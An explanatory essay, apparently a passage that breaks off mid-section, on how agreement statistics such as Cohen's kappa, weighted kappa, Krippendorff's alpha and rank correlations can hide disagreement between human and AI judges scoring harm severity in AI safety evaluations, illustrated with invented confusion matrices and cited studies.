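# How the choice of agreement statistic can hide disagreement between judges in AI safety evaluations

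## What safety judges score and how their agreement is calculated

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model responds to requests that could lead to harm, such as a request for help with a weapon or a question about whether chest pain can wait until morning. Evaluators send the model a fixed set of these prompts, and a judge scores how harmful each response is. The judge may be a person, for example a physician or a paid rater with written guidelines, or a second AI model, called an AI judge, that receives the prompt, the response and a set of instructions.

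A published safety result, such as a model responding harmfully to 4 percent of prompts, depends on the judge as well as the model. Evaluators therefore often ask two or more judges to score the same responses, and publish an agreement statistic to show how well the scores match. About half a dozen of these statistics are in common use, most of them borrowed from psychology, medicine and the study of texts. They measure different things, and the same set of safety scores can give 0.90 on one statistic and 0 on another.

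People did most of this grading when test sets were small. AI judges now do most of it, mainly because there are so many responses to grade. Putting 2,000 prompts to ten models produces 20,000 responses, and a rater who spends two minutes on each needs about 670 hours. Every new version of a model adds more. An AI judge can grade them quickly and cheaply, and it spares people weeks of reading about suicide and abuse.

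The AI judge also needs checking. Usually, people and the AI judge score the same sample of responses, and if their scores match well enough, the evaluators let the AI judge score the rest. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) say in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that reports present this validation as a set of agreement statistics. So readers' ability to assess the AI judge depends heavily on what those statistics can detect.

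Harm scores are ordered. A harm scale runs from harmless through mild to severe, or from 1 to 5, and a judge who calls a severe response mild makes a smaller error than one who calls it harmless. Many evaluations reduce the scale to a yes-or-no label, harmful or not. Agreement on that label is categorical agreement, and it doesn't show whether the judges also agree on how bad the harmful responses are. Severity agreement among harmful items measures this by comparing the judges' scores on only the responses that both call harmful.

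Harm scores are also skewed. Current models refuse most plainly dangerous requests and handle most ordinary ones acceptably, so most responses get the lowest harm score. The share of harmful responses, called the prevalence, is therefore often small, though harmful responses may be the majority in a test built from attack prompts that already work. When prevalence is low, any statistic that averages over all the responses mostly reflects how the judges score the harmless ones.

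### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, or raw agreement, is the number of items on which two judges give the same score, divided by the number of items. It's easy to compute and read, but hard to compare between studies. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey of agreement coefficients, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives two reasons. First, percent agreement depends on the number of levels. Two judges who pick labels at random, each equally often, agree on half the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three. A harm scale with more levels therefore lowers percent agreement even if the judges are no worse. Second, some levels are more common than others. If nearly everything gets the label "harmless", two judges will match most of the time whether or not they can recognise harm.

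*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) repeats a claim from older literature that percent agreement has no valid interpretation as reliability, "not even when it measures 100%". For example, two judges who call every response harmless agree perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show whether either of them would notice a harmful response.

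Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

where po is the observed agreement as a fraction and pe is the agreement to expect by chance. "Chance" has a specific meaning here. It depends on each judge's marginals, that is, how often the judge uses each level, ignoring which items got it. Imagine two judges who keep their marginals but hand out the levels without reading the responses. For each level, multiply the first judge's rate of using it by the second judge's rate. The sum over all levels is pe.

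The numerator is then the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. González-Prieto and colleagues quote Cohen's description of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative when the judges agree less often than expected by chance.

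Rao and Callison-Burch give a small invented table that makes agreement easy to calculate by hand. Their AI judge decides whether an answer meets a criterion. If we read the positive verdict as "harmful", the table compares a safety judge with a human reference on 100 responses.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reference: harmless | 20 | 30 | 50 |
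| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A table like this, which counts how often each pair of scores occurs, is called a confusion matrix. The judge and the reference agree on 40 + 30 = 70 responses, so po is 0.70. (Percent agreement with a reference is usually called accuracy.) The reference score is "harmful" for 50 percent of the responses, and the judge's score is "harmful" for 60 percent. By chance, both scores would be "harmful" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the responses and "harmless" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so pe is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means that the agreement is 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

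The judge flags 40 of the 50 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 0.80, and passes 30 of the 50 harmless ones, a specificity of 0.60. If the two error counts were swapped, so that the judge missed 20 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, accuracy would still be 0.70 and kappa would still be 0.40. But sensitivity would drop to 0.67 (40 of 60) and specificity would rise to 0.75 (30 of 40). Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this swap leaves every symmetric coefficient unchanged, including the correlations below. These coefficients therefore can't distinguish a judge that misses harm from one that flags too many harmless responses. This is a serious gap in a safety evaluation, where the two mistakes have very different consequences.

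### Correlation, and five names for one number

Evaluations with numeric harm scores often report a correlation instead. Pearson's is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x and y are the two judges' scores for a response and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It is high if the responses that one judge scores above their own average are also the ones that the other judge scores above theirs, and by proportionate amounts. Spearman's correlation is the same formula with ranks in place of scores: sort the responses from least to most harmful, replace each score by its position, and give tied responses the average of the positions they occupy. If a judge calls 90 out of 100 responses harmless, all 90 get the rank 45.5. Kendall's tau-b is another rank correlation. It goes through the pairs of responses, counts those that the two judges put in the same order, subtracts those they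 put in opposite orders, and adjusts for ties.

Judges' scores can correlate perfectly without agreeing. González-Prieto and colleagues explain that correlation measures how closely the scores follow some straight line Y = a + bX, while agreement requires the line Y = X. Suppose one judge scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are both exactly 1, but the judges never give the same score, and kappa is slightly below zero. If the evaluation counts responses scored 3 or higher as harmful, the first judge reports one harmful response and the second reports three.

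On yes-or-no labels something else happens, and Rao and Callison-Burch make it the centre of their paper. Code "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, and write the confusion matrix as *a* (both say harmful), *b* (only the reference does), *c* (only the judge does) and *d* (both say harmless). Pearson's formula then reduces to the phi coefficient:

phi = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

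For the table above, this is (1,200 − 200) / √6,000,000, or 0.408. The Matthews correlation coefficient, popular in machine learning, is the same formula.

With only two labels, the rank correlations also equal phi. All the zeros tie and share one average rank, and all the ones share another, so ranking just replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change Pearson's correlation, so Spearman's equals Pearson's. For Kendall's tau-b, the reference and the judge order a pair of responses the same way only when both call one response harmful and both call the other harmless. There are *ad* such pairs, and *bc* pairs that they order in opposite ways. Tau-b divides the difference, *ad* − *bc*, by the square root of the number of pairs the reference does not tie times the number the judge does not tie. That square root is √((a + b)(c + d) × (a + c)(b + d)),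 so the result is phi.

On yes-or-no data, Pearson, Spearman, Kendall's tau-b, phi and Matthews correlations all have the same value, provided that each judge uses both labels at least once. Otherwise they are all undefined. If a paper reports three of them for a harmful-or-not label, the second and third add no evidence, though they may look like corroboration.

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on AI judges. The papers that report several correlations side by side do so mainly for graded scores, where the correlations can differ. I would therefore take the result as a rule for reading binary safety labels more than as a finding about widespread malpractice.

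Kappa is the only coefficient in this group that adds anything to phi. Both have *ad* − *bc* as the numerator, and both denominators are means of the products (a + b)(b + d) and (a + c)(c + d), which are 2,000 and 3,000 in the example. Kappa divides by their arithmetic mean, 2,500, and phi divides by their geometric mean, about 2,449. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. The two coefficients are equal only if both judges use "harmful" equally often.

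In the example, the judge's rate is 60 percent and the reference's is 50, and kappa (0.400) is only slightly below phi (0.408). The gap can be much larger. González-Prieto and colleagues give a table in which two researchers screen 15 papers for a literature review. One accepts 4 papers, and the other accepts the same 4 and 5 more, which gives a kappa of 0.39 and a phi of 0.49. A gap that large is a sign that one judge has a lower threshold than the other.

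### Weighted kappa

Plain kappa ignores the order of the levels. Lamichhane and Yue (2026), in *TripleGrader*, who built a tool for grading extracted facts from 0 to 10, note that it counts a 9 against an 8 as a full disagreement, the same as a 9 against a 2. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, had dealt with this by letting disagreements count according to their gravity:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ w(i, j) × O(i, j) / Σ w(i, j) × E(i, j)

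O(i, j) is the share of items to which the first judge gave level i and the second gave level j. E(i, j) is the share expected by chance, which is the first judge's rate for level i times the second's for level j. The weight w(i, j) is the size of the disagreement, and it is zero if the levels are equal. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the judges' weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance with the same marginals. If every disagreement gets the weight 1, the formula gives plain kappa.

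The two standard sets of weights are linear weights, which grow with the distance between levels, and quadratic weights, which grow with the square of that distance. On a scale of harmless, mild and severe, a disagreement between harmless and severe counts twice as much as one between adjacent levels under linear weights, and four times as much under quadratic weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, because any constant factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

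Artstein and Poesio work through an example with three labels for dialogue utterances: statements, requests for information, and "checks", which they place halfway between the other two. Here it is with the labels in that order.

| | A: statement | A: check | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 46 | 0 | 6 | 52 |
| B: check | 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| B: request | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
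| Total | 46 | 10 | 44 | 100 |

Judges A and B agree on 88 of the 100 utterances. Chance agreement is 0.396, so plain kappa is 0.80. Weighted kappa gives a weight of 1 to each of the six disagreements that span the whole scale and 0.5 to each of the six that span half of it, so the observed disagreement is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. Applying the same weights to the chance table gives an expected disagreement of 0.49, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.09 / 0.49 = 0.816. If the distances are squared, the half-scale disagreements count 0.25 each, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.075 / 0.433 = 0.827.

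The three versions differ by no more than 0.03 here. That is not very surprising with only three levels and nearly 90% of the items on the diagonal, but we shouldn't expect it with a longer scale. For 1-to-5 ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa or another coefficient that respects the order of the ratings. Someone must still choose the weights, and mathematics alone can't determine whether mistaking severe harm for none is two, four or twenty times as bad as mistaking it for mild harm.

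### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its original form compares two judges who have both scored every item. Safety evaluations frequently have three or more judges, some of whom skipped some of the responses. Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on the analysis of media content, developed a coefficient that copes with this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

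alpha = 1 − Do / De

The observed disagreement, Do, is the average distance between two scores that different judges gave to the same item. The expected disagreement, De, is the average distance between two scores drawn from the pool of all scores, regardless of judge or item. The calculation excludes items with only one score because there is no second score to compare.

The user has to choose how to measure the distance between two scores. The nominal distance is 0 if the scores are equal and 1 if they are not, regardless of the order of the levels. The interval distance is the square of their numerical difference, so 1 against 3 counts four times as much as 1 against 2. The ordinal distance depends on how often the judges use the levels between the two scores.

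Krippendorff applies several distances to one set of scores, in which four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5 and 7 of the 48 possible scores are missing. With the nominal distance, observed disagreement (Do) is 0.20 and expected disagreement (De) is 0.78, which gives an alpha of 0.743. With the interval distance, Do is 0.43, De is 2.87 and alpha is 0.849. Alpha is higher with the interval distance because three quarters of the mismatches are between neighbouring levels, which that distance counts as small relative to the gaps that random pairing would produce. A reported alpha is therefore incomplete unless the distance is named.

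Alpha and kappa also calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each judge's own marginals, while alpha uses the pooled scores. Of the two researchers who screened 15 papers, one said yes 4 times and the other 9 times. With separate marginals, their chance agreement is (4/15 × 9/15) + (11/15 × 6/15) = 0.453. Pooling gives 13 yeses among 30 verdicts, which raises chance agreement to 0.509. With raw agreement of 66.7 percent, kappa is 0.39 and alpha, which also includes a small correction for sample size, is 0.34.

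Researchers have long argued about which method is right. Artstein and Poesio think much of the argument rests on a misconception. They say that separate marginals describe the chance agreement of these particular judges, while pooled scores describe that of arbitrary judges. In practice, the choice matters when judges differ in leniency, meaning that one steadily scores lower on the harm scale than another. Kappa's chance term absorbs part of this difference, which reduces the penalty for it, whereas alpha's does not. If the judges use the levels at similar rates, the choice hardly matters. In the dialogue example above, alpha with the same half-step weights is 0.816, the same as weighted kappa to three decimals.

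The switch can happen automatically. The tool by Lamichhane and Yue computes a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa for two graders, but uses a pooled version similar to Fleiss' kappa for three or more. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges. Although it shares a name with Cohen's kappa, it estimates chance agreement from the judges' pooled scores, as alpha does. On yes-or-no labels with no missing scores, it is almost equal to alpha. Rao and Callison-Burch show that alpha exceeds it by (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / (number of items × number of judges). For 100 items, three judges and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the difference is 0.0013, so reporting both adds almost no information.

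### The customary labels

Most papers use a scale from 1977 to interpret a kappa such as 0.40. Landis and Koch (1977) introduced it in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* so that they could describe the kappas in their analysis consistently. They were analysing how two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis for 43 percent of the 149 Winnipeg patients. On the scale, agreement is "poor" for a kappa below zero, "slight" from zero to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that.

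They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. On their scale, the kappa of 0.40 from the worked table would be "fair".

Alpha has its own customary thresholds, which go back to Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. Researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667. By these thresholds, the data from the four observers and 12 items support only tentative conclusions under the nominal distance (0.743) but are reliable under the interval distance (0.849).

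### Agreement with whom, and about what

The formulas can be applied to any columns of scores, whoever produced them. A kappa of 0.8 in a safety paper may therefore be evidence about different things, so the reader has to check whose scores were compared.

Agreement between two judges of equal standing, such as two AI judges or two physicians, shows whether the scoring is reproducible, or would come out much the same with another judge of that kind. Artstein and Poesio treat reproducibility as a precondition for anything further, since if judges contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scoring scheme does not fit the material. But reproducible scores can still be wrong, because two observers can share a prejudice. Lamichhane and Yue make the same point about graders who misread a guideline in the same way. AI judges may be especially prone to shared errors, because many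 of them learned from similar data and may have identical instructions. For example, two AI judges that both pass any response ending with advice to see a doctor will agree on passing one that recommends a fatal dose and then adds that advice.

The 0.8 may instead come from comparing an AI judge with a human reference. This is a stronger test, because the judge can't do well on it just by resembling other AI judges. It also treats the two columns differently. The reference counts as the truth, so every mismatch counts as an error by the judge, and terms like accuracy and sensitivity apply.

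A coefficient that compares a judge with a reference cannot show whether the reference is right. The reference might be one rater's opinion, a majority vote among three, or an expert panel's verdict after discussion, and readers cannot tell which from the kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch concede that their advice assumes reliable human labels, and that this assumption is shaky for the subjective, open-ended tasks on which people use AI judges most. Some disagreement among humans may be information about the response rather than noise in the labels.

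An AI judge's agreement with humans is easier to interpret when we know how well the humans agreed with each other. If two physicians reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, an AI judge that reaches 0.5 with one of them agrees with that physician about as well as the other physician does. We can't tell from the judge's kappa alone whether the disagreement comes from the judge, the physicians or the harm scale.

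## A constructed example in which random severity grades score high agreement

This example uses invented data so that the judge's fault is known in advance. A human and an AI judge score the same 200 responses on a harm scale of 1 (harmless), 2 (mild) and 3 (severe). Both give a 1 to the same 180 responses. The human calls 10 of the remaining 20 mild and the other 10 severe. The AI judge also scores all 20 as harmful, but it chooses between mild and severe no better than a coin toss would. It splits each group of 10 evenly, calling 5 responses mild and 5 severe.

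| | AI judge: harmless | AI judge: mild | AI judge: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmless | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Human: mild | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Human: severe | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 10 | 10 | 200 |

If the human's grades are correct, the AI judge's choice between mild and severe carries no information. A response it calls severe is as likely to be mild as one it calls mild.

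### The calculations

The judges agree on the label, harmful or not, for all 200 responses. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (1 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 1.00.

On the full scale, the two judges give the same score to 180 + 5 + 5 = 190 responses, or 95 percent. Both use the three levels at rates of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815. Unweighted kappa is (0.95 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.73.

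For weighted kappa, the observed disagreement is 10/200 = 0.05 with either linear or quadratic weights, because all ten mismatches are one level apart. By chance, the judges would split between harmless and mild on a proportion 0.09 of the responses, between harmless and severe on another 0.09, and between mild and severe on 0.005. With linear weights, the expected disagreement is 0.09 + 2 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.275, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.05 / 0.275 = 0.82. With quadratic weights, the expected disagreement is 0.09 + 4 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.455, and weighted kappa is 0.89.

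Pearson's correlation equals the quadratic-weighted kappa here because the two judges have identical marginals. Each judge's scores have a mean of 1.15 and a variance of 0.2275. The covariance is 0.2025, so the correlation is 0.2025 / 0.2275 = 0.89.

Spearman's correlation is calculated from ranks. The 180 harmless responses share rank 90.5, the 10 mild ones share 185.5 and the 10 severe ones share 195.5. These ranks deviate from the average rank of 100.5 by −10, +85 and +95. The products of the two judges' deviations for each response sum to 180 × 100 + 5 × 85² + 10 × 85 × 95 + 5 × 95² = 180,000. Each judge's squared deviations sum to 180 × 100 + 10 × 85² + 10 × 95² = 180,500. The correlation is 180,000 / 180,500 = 0.997.

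If we remove the 180 harmless responses, the judges agree on 10 of the remaining 20, the number expected by chance, so kappa is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. The correlations are also 0, and the AI judge calls half of the severe responses mild.

| Statistic | All 200 responses | The 20 harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 95% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.82 | 0 |
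| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.89 | 0 |
| Pearson | 0.89 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.997 | 0 |
| Alpha, nominal | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| Alpha, interval | 0.89 | 0.025 |
| Alpha, ordinal | 0.997 | 0.025 |

The 0.025 comes from alpha's correction for small samples. On the customary 1977 scale, the coefficients in the middle column range from "substantial" to "almost perfect".

### Why the harmless responses matter so much

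Every kappa and alpha in the table divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, which is roughly what would result if someone shuffled one judge's scores at random across all 200 responses. Pairs of one harmless and one harmful score account for 97 to 99 percent of the expected disagreement (0.18 of 0.185 for unweighted kappa, 0.27 of 0.275 for linear weights and 0.45 of 0.455 for quadratic weights).

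The judges have none of that disagreement because they agree perfectly on which responses are harmful, so their disagreement about severity is small by comparison. Among the 20 harmful responses alone, shuffling the grades would produce no more disagreement than there already is, so the ratio is 1.

A judge that gets severity exactly backwards, calling all 10 mild responses severe and all 10 severe ones mild, does nearly as well. Exact agreement with the human drops to 90 percent, unweighted kappa to 0.46 and quadratic weighted kappa to 0.78. But Spearman's correlation and ordinal alpha are both still 0.994, only 0.006 lower than they would be if every severity grade were correct.

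### Alpha's ordinal distance

Ordinal alpha is so high because it measures the distance between two levels by how many scores lie between them. Krippendorff adds up all the scores at the levels in between and half the scores at each of the two levels being compared, then squares the total. In his worked data, the first three levels have 9, 13 and 10 scores, so the distance from first to third is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5 before squaring.

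In the invented data, the two judges together produce 400 scores: 360 harmless, 20 mild and 20 severe. The distances before squaring are:

- harmless to mild: 180 + 10 = 190
- harmless to severe: 180 + 20 + 10 = 210
- mild to severe: 10 + 10 = 20

Their squares are 36,100, 44,100 and 400. A mismatch between mild and severe counts about one ninetieth as much as one between harmless and mild. Calling a harmless response severe counts only 1.2 times as much as calling it mild, compared with four times as much under the interval distance.

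Ten of the 200 responses have a mismatch of size 400, so the observed disagreement is 0.05 × 400 = 20. Two scores drawn at random from the pool of 400 are one harmless and one mild with probability 0.0902, one harmless and one severe with the same probability, and one mild and one severe with probability 0.0050. The expected disagreement is 0.0902 × 36,100 + 0.0902 × 44,100 + 0.0050 × 400, or about 7,238. Alpha is 1 − 20 / 7,238 = 0.997.

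The harmless responses raise this coefficient in two ways. They supply most of the mismatched pairs in the expected disagreement, as they do for kappa, and they increase the distance between harmless and every other grade. Adding another thousand harmless responses would further reduce the relative weight of a mild-severe mismatch, without any change in how the judges view severity.

Ordinal alpha is higher than nominal alpha in the invented data (0.997 against 0.73) and in Krippendorff's worked data, which aren't dominated by one level (0.815 against 0.743). *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how inconsistently AI judges score the same material, says that the ordinal distance often gives a larger observed disagreement than the nominal distance, and hence a smaller alpha. But the ordinal distance also makes the expected disagreement larger, and alpha depends only on the ratio of the two.

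The name "ordinal alpha" is also ambiguous. The ordinal option in the R package *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) squares the difference between the level numbers, so it treats neighbouring levels as equally far apart. This is the interval distance, and it gives an alpha of 0.89 here. Two papers could analyse these 200 responses and both report an "ordinal alpha", one of 0.89 and the other of 0.997.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by printing the count-based formula next to its headline result, an ordinal alpha of 0.91 for five judges on a 0-to-10 scale. Readers would still need to know how the scores are spread over the eleven levels. If most scores fall on one or two levels, the judges can disagree widely over the rarely used levels without lowering alpha much.

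### Spearman's correlation has the same weakness

In each judge's ranking, harmless and mild responses are 95 places apart, and mild and severe ones only 10. These gaps are exactly half of alpha's distances of 190 and 20, because alpha's ordinal distance is also a difference between average ranks, but it ranks both judges' scores together. That is why the two coefficients agree to three decimals. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that the coefficients are the same for two raters when there are no ties. Nearly all the scores in the example are tied, but the coefficients still differ only by alpha's small-sample correction, because the two judges use each level the same number of times.

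Statisticians know this problem from data with many zeros, such as insurance claims, where most customers never file one. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, warn that rank correlations can mislead when applied directly to such data. Their follow-up, *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025), splits Spearman's correlation into a part that comes from the boundary between zero and positive values and a part that comes from the order among the positive values. If "harmless" is the zero and the judges never disagree about it, the formula shortens to

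rho = 3 × p₀ × p₊ + p₊³ × rho₊

where p₀ is the share of harmless responses, p₊ the share of harmful ones and rho₊ the correlation among the harmful ones. This version of rho makes no adjustment for ties and so can't reach 1. In the example, the boundary part is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27. The severity part is 0.001 × rho₊, and with two equally common levels rho₊ is at most 0.75. Perfect severity grades would therefore bring the total to 0.27075, and random ones leave it at 0.27. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.997 again, the ordinary Spearman correlation.

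Arends and colleagues worry mainly about the reverse error, in which a strong association looks weak because ties have lowered the maximum possible value. In one of their simulations, the estimate is 0.35 and the maximum is 0.40. But their first paper's method for studying association "away from zero" also suits severity grades. It computes the correlation on only the items for which both variables are above zero.

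### When severity disagreement stays hidden

The first condition is a large share of harmless responses. The table below keeps the coin-tossing judge and varies only the prevalence of harmful responses, half of which are mild and half severe. For prevalence p, kappa is 1 − 1/(4 − 3p), quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 1/(10 − 9p), and Spearman's correlation is 1 − p²/(2 − p)².

| Prevalence | Exact agreement | Kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa | Spearman |
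|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.997 |
| 25% | 87.5% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.82 for a judge that can't tell mild from severe. Severity agreement among the harmful responses is 50 percent in every row. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove the general version of this for measures of classifiers. Measures that average within one true class don't change when the classes become more or less common, provided the mix inside the class stays the same, but measures that pool the classes generally do.

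The judges must also agree reliably on which responses are harmful. Another invented judge grades 5 of the 10 mild responses as harmless but grades the other 15 harmful responses correctly. It matches the human on 97.5 percent of responses, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.87 and its ordinal alpha 0.86, because each of its five errors crosses the long gap between harmless and mild. An evaluator who chose between this judge and the coin-tosser by either coefficient would pick the coin-tosser. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.94 for this judge and 0.89 for the coin-tosser, so an evaluator using it would make the opposite choice.

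The example seems to contradict the usual complaint that skewed data makes kappa and alpha too low, because the invented judges never disagree about which items belong to the rare category. Skew lowers the coefficients when judges do disagree about this. In the experiments reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, the coefficients fell from about 0.37 to about 0.04 as the categories went from evenly used to extremely skewed.

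Agreement statistics hide disagreement about severity most easily when few responses are severe. Suppose that 18 of the 20 harmful responses are mild and 2 are severe, and that the AI judge grades all 20 as mild, so it misses every severe response. Across the whole test, exact agreement is 99 percent, kappa is 0.94, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.95 and Spearman's correlation is 0.9995. Among the harmful responses alone, exact agreement is still 90 percent, but kappa is 0.

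A medical study with a similar three-level scale shows the pattern in real scores. Hughes, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Clinical Context Improve the Reliability of Rheumatologists Grading Digital Ulcers*, asked specialists to grade photographs of finger lesions as no ulcer, inactive ulcer or active ulcer. The 25 specialists who also received clinical details, such as pain and discharge, graded ten of the photographs twice. The quadratic weighted kappa between their first and second grades was 0.71. Kappa was 0.82 for distinguishing ulcers from no ulcer, but only 0.41 (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.60) for distinguishing inactive from active ulcers. A reader who saw only the 0.71 would overestimate how consistently these specialists graded severity, even though most of the photographs showed likely ulcers rather than healthy fingers.

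When Hughes and colleagues compared different specialists with each other, the overall kappa was a poor 0.36, so it didn't hide their disagreement. Kappa was 0.26 for ulcer versus no ulcer and 0.21 for inactive versus active. The specialists agreed too little on whether there was an ulcer for that distinction to raise the overall figure.

### Rank correlation as evidence of calibration

A judge is well calibrated if a given score, such as 7, means the same from the judge as from a human. Safety researchers sometimes offer a rank correlation as evidence of this. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy or sabotage, and has an AI judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. The tool's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. To assess the judge's calibration, the paper first reports a Spearman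 correlation of 0.86 between Claude Opus 4.1 and human scores on 40 transcripts. This can't establish that the judge is well calibrated, because a more lenient judge could have the same correlation but score fewer transcripts at 7 or above.

Gupta and colleagues then run a better check, grouping the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). They find that Opus 4.1 and the humans agree most consistently on low and high scores, which is directly relevant to a result that depends on a cutoff at 7. For most of the other ten judge models, though, they report only an "acceptable correlation".

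Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) uses Spearman's correlation for "relative calibration", which is enough if a reviewer only wants to find, say, the 50 worst sessions, and mean absolute error for cases where a fixed score triggers a review. The best model on one measure wasn't always the best on the other. But when most items are harmless, even a high Spearman correlation can fail to show whether a reviewer would find the worst ones. In the invented data, the correlation is 0.997, yet a reviewer who takes the ten responses that the AI judge calls severe gets five severe ones, no more than a random draw of ten from the 20 harmful responses would give on average. The mean absolute error over all 200 responses is also misleadingly low, at 0.05 levels, compared with 0.5 among the harmful ones. Apollo built its test set by inserting failures into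 coding sessions, so clean sessions probably don't dominate it, but they would if a company computed the same two measures on its ordinary traffic.

A gap between alpha and Spearman's correlation is also easy to misread. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges score the same outputs. The two coefficients were low and nearly equal, for example 0.51 and 0.55 on faithfulness to a source text. They reason that judges who merely used the scale differently would have a low alpha and a high Spearman correlation, so scale use alone cannot explain the disagreement. That seems fair for their data. On skewed scores, however, alpha can fall below Spearman's correlation even when the judges use the scale in the same way. The invented judges use each level as often as each other, and still have an interval alpha of 0.89 and a Spearman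 correlation of 0.997.

Requiring a second kind of statistic catches some weak judges. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 AI judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test that compared their kappa with the kappa between humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, likewise recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately, on the grounds that correlation indicates whether a judge preserves the experts' ordering. In the invented data, however, correlation doesn't indicate this for the responses where the order matters most.

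### What the high coefficients get right

A statistician could reply that nothing is wrong with these coefficients. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, distinguish agreement, which is how close the scores are, from reliability, which is how well a measurement can tell members of a particular population apart despite its errors. Reliability depends on how varied the population is. *Reliability and statistical power* also explains that a more varied group gives a higher coefficient when the measurement error is the same. Vanbelle and colleagues add that quadratic weighted kappa began as a measure of agreement, but later work showed that it estimates reliability.

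On this view the high values are correct. The main difference among the 200 responses is between harmful and harmless, and the AI judge separates the two without error. If it only has to flag responses for people to read, its random severity grades matter very little, and a judge that missed five mild responses could well be worse.

The reply holds as long as the evaluation only claims to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. Once it publishes an average severity or a count of severe responses, what matters is agreement on the harmful responses, where the AI judge has a kappa of 0. Suppose the judge scores two new models, each with 20 harmful responses out of 200, and all 20 are mild for one model and severe for the other. If the judge keeps splitting harmful responses evenly, it will report 10 mild and 10 severe for each model.

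## Rare harms, high raw agreement and low kappa

The invented judges above had high coefficients because they never disagreed about which responses were harmful. Real judges do disagree, and when harm is rare, a modest number of false alarms can bring kappa close to zero while percent agreement stays above 90 percent. Some researchers see this as a fault in kappa, and others see it as a fair warning about the judge or the test set.

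### One judge at three prevalences

Suppose that an AI judge flags 90 percent of harmful responses (sensitivity 0.90) and passes 95 percent of harmless ones (specificity 0.95), and that the human reference is always right. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are harmful. The judge flags 90 of those and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. It agrees with the reference on 90 + 9,405 = 9,495 responses, or 95 percent, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 90 out of 585, or 15 percent.

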